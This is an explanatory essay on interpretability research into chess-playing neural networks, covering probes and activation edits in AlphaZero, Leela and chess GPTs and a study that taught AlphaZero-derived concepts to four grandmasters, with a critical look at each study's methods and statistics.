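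Accuracy also predicted Elo loss poorly. Pálsson and Björnsson used the probe results for five concepts to predict the Elo loss of the sixth. When they used accuracy alone, the average error was between 8.8 and 9.8 Elo points, depending on the probe, which is hardly better than the 10.2 points from guessing the mean loss of the other five concepts. When they used the fall in accuracy after retraining, the average error was between 3.7 and 5.8 points.

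The study tested only six concepts, and a correlation based on six points must exceed 0.81 to differ from zero at the 95 percent level. Only the correlations in the middle column do. The comparison among the three probe types is even less certain. The study also examined a single layer of a shallow network, whereas the AlphaZero results depend on changes over twenty layers and a million training steps.

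Measuring a concept's importance by Elo loss also has limits. A version trained without positions in which only one side has a queen still scored 45.5 percent against the full version, and it valued the queen only about half a pawn lower. It must have learned most of the queen's value from other positions. The Elo loss therefore measures the effect of missing certain training examples, which may be far smaller than the effect of no longer being able to take the queen into account. Pálsson and Björnsson add that removing positions may also remove other useful concepts that occur in them.

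### Why it is hard to change one concept at a time

The most direct way to test whether the network uses a concept is to change the concept, keep everything else the same and see whether the output changes. This is rarely possible in chess. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to the king. Suppose White has a king on e1, a queen on e2 and a pawn on d4, and Black has a rook on e8 and a king on f8. The e-file is otherwise empty, so the rook can capture the queen. The table shows three ways to prevent the capture.

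| Change to the position | Can Black capture the queen? | Is White in check? | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | – |
| Move the queen to d3 | No | Yes | Mobility and king safety |
| Remove the rook | No | No | Material, by five points |
| Move the pawn from d4 to e4 | No | No | Pawn structure, and the e-file is no longer open |

Moving the queen away means it can no longer be captured, but it also exposes the king and puts White in check. The other two edits avoid the check, but each changes something else that could affect the network's forecast. Comparing many edits might average out some of these side effects, but a single pair of positions cannot isolate the concept.

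Researchers can instead leave the position alone and edit the activations. Suppose a linear probe for some concept has weights w. Adding δw/‖w‖² to the layer's activations raises the probe's prediction by exactly δ, and no smaller change does so. If the probe for another concept has weights v, its prediction changes at the same time by

δ(v · w) / ‖w‖².

If the probe weights for two concepts are w = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), adding w to the activations raises the first concept by 1 and the second by 0.6. Editing one concept this way therefore changes the other unless their weight vectors are at right angles. McGrath and colleagues also warn that an edit may put the network in a state unlike any it normally reaches, causing later layers to produce nonsense. For example, AlphaZero's activations always lie between 0 and 15, and an edit could easily make some of them negative.

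Such edits can work in another type of chess network. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on the move lists of 94 million Lichess games. The model learned to continue a game from its previous moves, without receiving the board or the rules. The researchers fitted linear probes that identify the piece on each square, then used the probes' weights to erase from the activations the piece that the model was most likely to move.

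If the edit works, the model should continue as if that piece had disappeared. On average, the edited model gave 88.8 percent of its probability to moves that were legal on the board without the piece, compared with 41 percent for the unedited model. The probe edits changed the model's first choice in 99.95 percent of cases, while random edits of the same size changed it in only 1.25 percent. The effect therefore came from the direction the probe found rather than from the disturbance itself. Much smaller edits had little effect, and much larger ones produced nonsense, as McGrath and colleagues had feared.

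This is good evidence that the model uses the piece locations its probes detect, but it applies only partly to AlphaZero, which receives the piece locations as input. Davis and colleagues could also state exactly which moves should become illegal after each edit. There is no such rule for how a network's move probabilities should change when its king becomes slightly safer, so a failed edit would be much harder to interpret.

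Even a successful edit can leave doubts. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess reasoning in language models, argues that using only one type of intervention gives weak evidence, because the result may come from that intervention's side effects, so it uses six types. *MetaOthello* (2026) edits transformers that play variants of the board game Othello. In one variant, probe weights from the classic game changed the model's internal board about as well as the variant's own weights did, although the two sets of weights were only moderately similar. The similarity between two probes is therefore a poor guide to whether the network uses what they detect in the same way.

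### A correct move that the network finds and rejects

A network can also use information without choosing the move it favors. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of "forgotten puzzles", which an intermediate layer of their Leela transformer solved but the complete network did not. A collection selected for difficult look-ahead contained 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the complete network solved.

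To test whether the network had worked out the solution in these cases, the researchers repeated three tests that Jenner and colleagues had developed in 2024 for solved puzzles. The first was a probe for the player's next move in the solution, after the opponent's reply. The second replaced the activations of a single square with those from a slightly altered position, and the third cut a connection that carries information about future moves. Each test gave results similar to those for solved puzzles, although the two interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The winning continuation was therefore decodable and still influenced the probability of the correct move, but the network gave another move the highest probability.

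In 97 percent of forgotten puzzles, where the network found the solution but then chose another move, its value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the chosen one. The correct moves were mostly sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. When the researchers shifted the activations to counter the late layers' bias toward safe moves, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. The bias was evidently strong enough to override the correct solution.

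### What comparisons between layers and checkpoints can answer

McGrath and colleagues accept most of these objections. Their main reply, which is also the idea behind the what-when-where plots, is that changes in score between layers and checkpoints are better evidence than any single score. This reply is strongest against the suspicion that the probe, rather than the network, computes the concept. If a probe could compute mobility itself, the same kind of probe should also succeed on the untrained network, but it does not.

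Comparisons between layers are less reliable than comparisons between checkpoints. Hewitt and Liang found that their linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, at 97.2 against 96.6 percent. But the first layer also scored higher on the control task, at 71.2 against 65.2 percent, so its small advantage may have arisen because the probe could memorise more easily from that layer. In AlphaZero, the L1 penalty could similarly favour layers that store a concept in few activations. A small difference between two layers therefore means little, but these effects are unlikely to explain a rise from near zero to a high score.

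The reply is weaker against confounders, because a confounder can also emerge at 32,000 training steps. But the plots narrow the possibilities, since a confounder would have to become decodable at the same layers and training steps as the concept. Mate threats become easier to predict through the whole network, while imbalance is easiest to predict in the early layers and then becomes harder. A single general quantity, such as how good the player's position is, could not produce both patterns.

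Comparing probes cannot establish that the network uses a concept. The regression on the value head comes closer to addressing that question, but it too measures only association. McGrath and colleagues propose changing the activations from which a probe predicts a concept and observing what happens in later layers. They did not run this experiment, and outside researchers cannot run it on AlphaZero without its parameters.

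## Finding concepts that nobody defined in advance

A linear probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. If AlphaZero's network computes something that no chess programmer ever thought of, probing for the 209 concepts on the list will not reveal it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add that a fixed list biases researchers towards the ideas on it.

The plateau after about layer 10 suggests that the list of concepts may leave a lot out, since McGrath and colleagues think the later layers may compute features that aren't on it. They tried two ways of examining the activations without a list. Five of them later joined a more ambitious project that tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas to four world-class grandmasters.

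### Splitting a layer into factors

Non-negative matrix factorisation describes a large table of numbers as sums of a few recurring patterns, called factors. McGrath and colleagues applied it to each layer separately. A layer produces 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, so its activations for one position form a table Z with 64 rows and 256 columns. The method approximates this table as

Z ≈ ΩF,

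where F contains 36 factors of 256 numbers each, and Ω contains 36 weights for every square. All the numbers in F and Ω must be zero or positive.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers per square, and the factors were (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A square with the activations (2, 1, 3) is twice the first factor plus the second, so its weights are 2 and 1. In AlphaZero, 36 weights replace 256 numbers per square, and the weighted sum of the factors only approximates the original activations.

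To find the factors, the group stacked the tables for 10,000 random positions into one table of 640,000 rows. A program then chose the factors and weights that minimised the squared difference between this table and its approximation. The same 36 factors had to serve every square and position, so each had to capture something that recurs. Because the factors and weights are never negative, factors cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to interpret as separate parts.

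The factors come without names. For a given position, each factor has 64 weights, one per square, which the researchers drew as shading on a chessboard. They then looked at the shaded boards for 50 random positions and tried to work out what the dark squares had in common. There were 720 factors to interpret, 36 in each of 20 layers.

Some factors have a clear meaning. In layer 1, one factor marks the squares that the player's diagonal-moving pieces can reach within three squares towards the upper right of the board. (Two convolutions cover only two squares, so the third may come from an extra convolution before the first block, or from counting the piece's own square.) Another factor does the same for the opponent's diagonal moves. Later layers extend these moves. This is the direct evidence that the network builds up possible moves step by step.

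A factor in layer 3 counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this count helps the network evaluate exchanges. Their probes could not have found the factor in this form, because each concept on their list assigns one number to the whole position, while this factor assigns one to every square. Another factor seems to mark good moves for the player. In one position, it has a high value on d2, where the opponent has left a queen undefended.

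The group could not explain most factors in the later layers. They suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that a late activation may no longer describe the square it is aligned with, or that a factor may be too complex to understand without tracing it back to earlier layers. They also regard their successful interpretations as provisional. These held in most of the positions they looked at, but the group would call an interpretation definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input.

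The number of factors matters because a network may have many specialised features that are each active in only a few positions. With 36 factors, the method has to merge such features or leave them out. A sparse autoencoder, which researchers now often use on language models, avoids this limit. It is a small network that turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of features f = ReLU(Wx + b) and then rebuilds x from them. Training minimises

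‖x − Df‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ,

where D holds one pattern of activations for each feature. The penalty is the same kind as in the chess probes, but here it limits how many features are active at once rather than how many weights are nonzero. For 256 activations, a sparse autoencoder might have several thousand features, only a few of them active on any one square. Someone still has to examine the positions that activate each feature and decide what they share, so the work of interpretation grows with the number of features. Outside researchers can train such autoencoders on Leela Chess Zero's public networks, but not on AlphaZero.

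### What single activations respond to

McGrath and colleagues also looked at individual activations. For each activation zᵢ and each number x in the input, they calculated the covariance

cov(zᵢ, x) = E[zᵢx] − E[zᵢ] · E[x],

where E is the average over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. Suppose a bishop stands on e4 in 10 percent of positions, and an activation averages 2 in those positions and 0.5 overall. The covariance is 0.1 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. It would be zero if the bishop's presence made no difference to the activation's average.

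A more common approach is to calculate how an activation would respond to a tiny change in the input. The group avoided it because almost every input number in chess is 0 or 1, and changing one of these slightly gives a value that never occurred in training.

They examined activations aligned with the square e4. In layer 1, these mostly respond to small patterns of pieces around e4. One responds to pieces on d3, e3 and f3 with empty squares in front of them. The chart for this activation also shows rooks on a1 and a8, although a1 is four squares from e4, too far away to affect a first-layer activation there. The pattern occurs mainly in certain openings, when the rooks are still in their corners, so the rooks appear only because of a correlation in the games, the same kind of confounding that affects probes.

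A few activations in layer 1 detect how a piece moves rather than its type. Some respond to either a bishop or a queen on a particular square, and others to either a rook or a queen. The network has apparently learned to group pieces by the lines along which they move.

The researchers then followed activations through all 20 layers. One responds to opposing central pawns in layer 1 and to much the same pattern in layer 20. The network needs to keep such information because the policy head has to use the positions of the pieces to give probability to legal moves. Another activation responds in layer 1 to an enemy light-squared bishop in the centre, but later to an enemy pawn on e4, and finally to a knight on c3, which attacks e4.

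This method analyzes one activation at a time, so it would miss a feature that exists only in a combination of activations. McGrath and colleagues leave open how activations combine into something like mobility. They end their 2021 paper by asking whether researchers can go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new.

### Searching for what only the machine knows

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, March 2025; preprint October 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues call everything the machine knows M and everything humans know H. Probing for material or king safety can find only the overlap, so they looked for the part of M outside H. Their best-known example of such knowledge is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators.

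They distinguish three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that humans lack. They count the last two as superhuman knowledge, so an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas qualifies.

They also use the word "concept" more broadly than McGrath and colleagues do. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it by a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer. Nobody needs to write a rule for it in advance. They look for concepts that explain a plan, a deliberate sequence of moves, so they use AlphaZero's search as well as its network.

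To find difficult positions, Schut and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero from its training history. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, which means that it would score about 61 percent against the weaker. From AlphaZero's games, they selected positions in which the two versions preferred different moves. The stronger version's choices in these positions reflect something AlphaZero learned late in training.

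AlphaZero's search supplies the rest of the material. For each position, it contains the line of play that AlphaZero considers best, along with many lines that it examined and rejected. Let zₜ⁺ be the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ those after t moves of a rejected one. A program then looks for the weights that minimise

Σᵢ |vᵢ|, such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t up to T,

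where T is the length of the lines. The weighted sum must be at least as high in the chosen line as in the rejected one at every step. Weights of zero would satisfy this trivially, so a working version has to demand some minimum difference.

Suppose the minimum difference is 1, the lines are two moves long and the layer has three activations. The chosen line's activations minus the rejected line's are (2, 0, 1) after one move and (2, −1, 0) after two. The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a difference of exactly 1 after each move. It uses only the first activation because that one separates the lines most strongly and consistently.

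For plans meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the program reverses the inequality, so that the weighted sum is lower in the chosen line. Schut and colleagues discard pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates and visits about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also compare the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off one or more moves later, which adds conditions.

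These few dozen inequalities barely constrain 16,384 weights, so the program will nearly always find some v that satisfies them, even if AlphaZero's choice had no single reason behind it. Schut and colleagues expect many of their candidates to be known ideas or to apply only to one position. The later filters therefore matter more than the search for v.

### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

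Schut and colleagues searched the last residual block and the policy head, partly because later layers tend to hold more complex concepts and are closer to the choice of a move. They also based this choice on a comparison of grandmaster games with AlphaZero's games. They fed 17,184 positions from each set of games through AlphaZero's network, stacked the activations for each set into a table, and calculated the table's rank, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. For example, an activation that always equals the sum of two others doesn't add to the rank.

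| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Last residual block | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Policy head | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games produce about 5 percent more directions than human games in the last residual block, and about 3 percent more in the policy head. Two smaller layers show almost no difference. Schut and colleagues treat the number of directions, called the rank, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. They ruled out the explanation that AlphaZero's positions are simply more varied, because the ranks of the raw input are nearly equal.

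That last step is not convincing, because positions can become more varied without raising the rank of the input. Let a and b be inputs that are each 1 if a certain piece stands on a certain square and 0 otherwise. Suppose positions in human games contain at most one of these pieces, while AlphaZero's games also contain positions with both. The input has rank 2 in both sets. If a layer passes on a and b and also calculates ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both pieces are present, the layer's output has rank 2 for the human games and 3 for AlphaZero's, although the network is the same and only the combinations of pieces differ.

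The higher rank may therefore mean only that AlphaZero reaches combinations that human players rarely do. That would not be evidence that AlphaZero understands something humans don't. Both tables come from AlphaZero's network, so the comparison reflects which positions people reach and doesn't measure what they know about them.

### Two filters

The more demanding filter tests whether a candidate concept can be taught to another network. Schut and colleagues first collect prototypes, positions in which the same weights v separate the chosen line from a rejected one at every step. They then pick a student, the latest AlphaZero checkpoint whose top move matches the final network's in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. This student can already play chess but hasn't yet learned the concept. They report that requiring concepts to be teachable removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

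The student trains on some of the prototypes to minimise the difference between its move probabilities and those of the final network. Schut and colleagues then count how often the two networks prefer the same move in prototypes that the student has not seen. For comparison, they train another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

The student that trained on prototypes improved much more. In the charted examples, the student was the checkpoint at 16,000 steps. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level on the concept that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. The test positions were new, so memorization cannot explain the improvement.

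However, the student trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the student trained on random positions, so some of the benefit must be general. The prototypes may just be better lessons, for example because AlphaZero clearly prefers one plan in them. A student trained on the prototypes of a different concept would have been a closer comparison, showing how much the particular concept contributes.

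The other filter concerns novelty. From each table of activations, Schut and colleagues extract directions that are at right angles to one another and have length 1. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the directions from human games, and a₁, a₂ and so on those from AlphaZero's. They ask which set can better reconstruct v. A candidate passes if, for every number of directions k that they tried,

(v · a₁)² + … + (v · aₖ)² > (v · h₁)² + … + (v · hₖ)².

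Each side measures how much of v the first k directions capture. This filter removed 27.1 percent of the candidates that survived the first filter. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

The test is relative, so a candidate can pass if human directions capture 80 percent of it and AlphaZero's capture 81 percent, even though human games contain most of it. The test also favours AlphaZero because the candidates come from AlphaZero's games. A more neutral version would use directions from a separate collection of positions with the same openings and material. The novelty filter probably removes many familiar ideas, but passing it is weak evidence that an idea is unknown to humans.

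### The study with four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the surviving concepts, using four grandmasters as participants. Each held or had held a world championship title, and all four ranked in the top 0.004 percent of internationally rated players.

Each grandmaster first solved four prototype puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came in the first phase and which in the last. They didn't tell the grandmasters which concept a puzzle belonged to, and they gave no verbal explanations. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, counting the repeats in the middle phase.

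| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) before they saw its solutions and in 24 of 51 (47 percent) afterwards. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. For the fourth grandmaster, Schut and colleagues report an improvement of 6 percent, which matches 7 of 16 puzzles rather than 7 of 15.

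Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average matches the table, which shows a total gain of 11 puzzles over 13 concepts, but the standard error looks too small. Eight concepts went up, two went down and three didn't change. With those counts and that total, the standard error is at least 0.32, which it reaches when five concepts gain 2 puzzles, three gain 1 and two lose 1.

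With a standard error of 0.32, the improvement would still be about 2.7 standard errors above zero. But the concepts are not fully independent, because each grandmaster solved the puzzles for three or four of them. If each grandmaster were equally likely to get better or worse, all four would improve by chance one time in sixteen. The improvement probably wasn't due to chance, but the sample is too small to estimate its size.

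### What the grandmasters may have learned

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed White's bishop to a natural square with 9.Be3, but AlphaZero chooses 9.Bg5. In its predicted line, Black attacks the bishop with 9...h6, and the bishop retreats to e3 anyway. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, where White's queen ends up, and Black plays 12...Ng4. White takes this knight with a pawn, lets Black's bishop capture the queen, and recaptures with the bishop from e3.

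The position after 10.Be3 is the same as after 9.Be3, the move the grandmaster wanted, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is now on h6. Four moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points for six. White has no immediate win and continues developing pieces. Schut and colleagues report that White is better in the final position because the pawn on h6 has weakened Black's king, and that White would be lost if the pawn had stayed on h7.

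Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a pawn move to create a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both well-known ideas. They consider the combination new, in which White provokes a slight weakness so that a long-term queen sacrifice will work several moves later.

In another puzzle for the same concept, which looks quite different, AlphaZero plays the quiet 21.Qd2 and later advances a pawn to b4, in front of its own king, to open the position. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the plan with b4 "not natural". This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

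Schut and colleagues concede that what these two puzzles have in common is not immediately clear. They tried to describe the concept with a graph linking it to human concepts. It had positive links to space and recaptures, which fits the examples but does little to explain what makes them one idea. The puzzles are grouped together because the same weights v fit both. It is uncertain whether a chess player would also group them together, so the grandmasters may have learned something other than the concept the researchers meant to teach.

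They may have learned, for instance, that AlphaZero's answers tend to be surprising. In a third puzzle, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack an exposed king, and most players would choose Rxh5. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and moves its pieces to the other side of the board. Anyone who has seen a dozen such solutions has good reason to distrust the obvious move in the next puzzle.

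Simply choosing quiet moves more often could produce these results. Suppose a grandmaster narrows each puzzle down to two moves, an obvious one and a quiet one, and AlphaZero always plays the quiet one. If the grandmaster chooses the quiet move in a quarter of the puzzles before the lesson and in half of them after it, the score rises from 25 to 50 percent without any knowledge of the particular concepts. The actual scores were 25 and 47 percent.

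Schut and colleagues raise this possibility. They argue that elite players are less open to such priming because they always look for moves that are not obvious. That is reasonable, but the study had no control group to test it. Half of a larger group could have seen AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts in the middle phase and then taken the same final test. If that half had improved just as much, the players would have been learning AlphaZero's general style rather than the specific concepts. The experiment with the student network at least included a comparison with random positions.

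The researchers call their result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study. Even on the narrowest reading, the result is an achievement, because a program selected positions in which world champions usually missed AlphaZero's move, and after a short lesson without words the champions found AlphaZero's move nearly twice as often in new positions. The evidence that AlphaZero holds separate, nameable concepts that human chess lacks is much weaker, since it depends on the novelty filter and the comments of four people.

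The study also does not settle what the later layers do. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts only near the end of the network, so they could not compare the number of unlisted concepts there with the number in earlier layers. They assumed that each plan has one main reason and that a weighted sum can express that reason. They expect that other methods would find other concepts.

AlphaZero's code and the grandmasters' individual answers remain private. But Schut and colleagues have published all the study's puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, so other researchers could repeat the human part with more players and a proper control group, without access to the network. Schut and colleagues also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero during the lesson, so they can see why their first choice fails.
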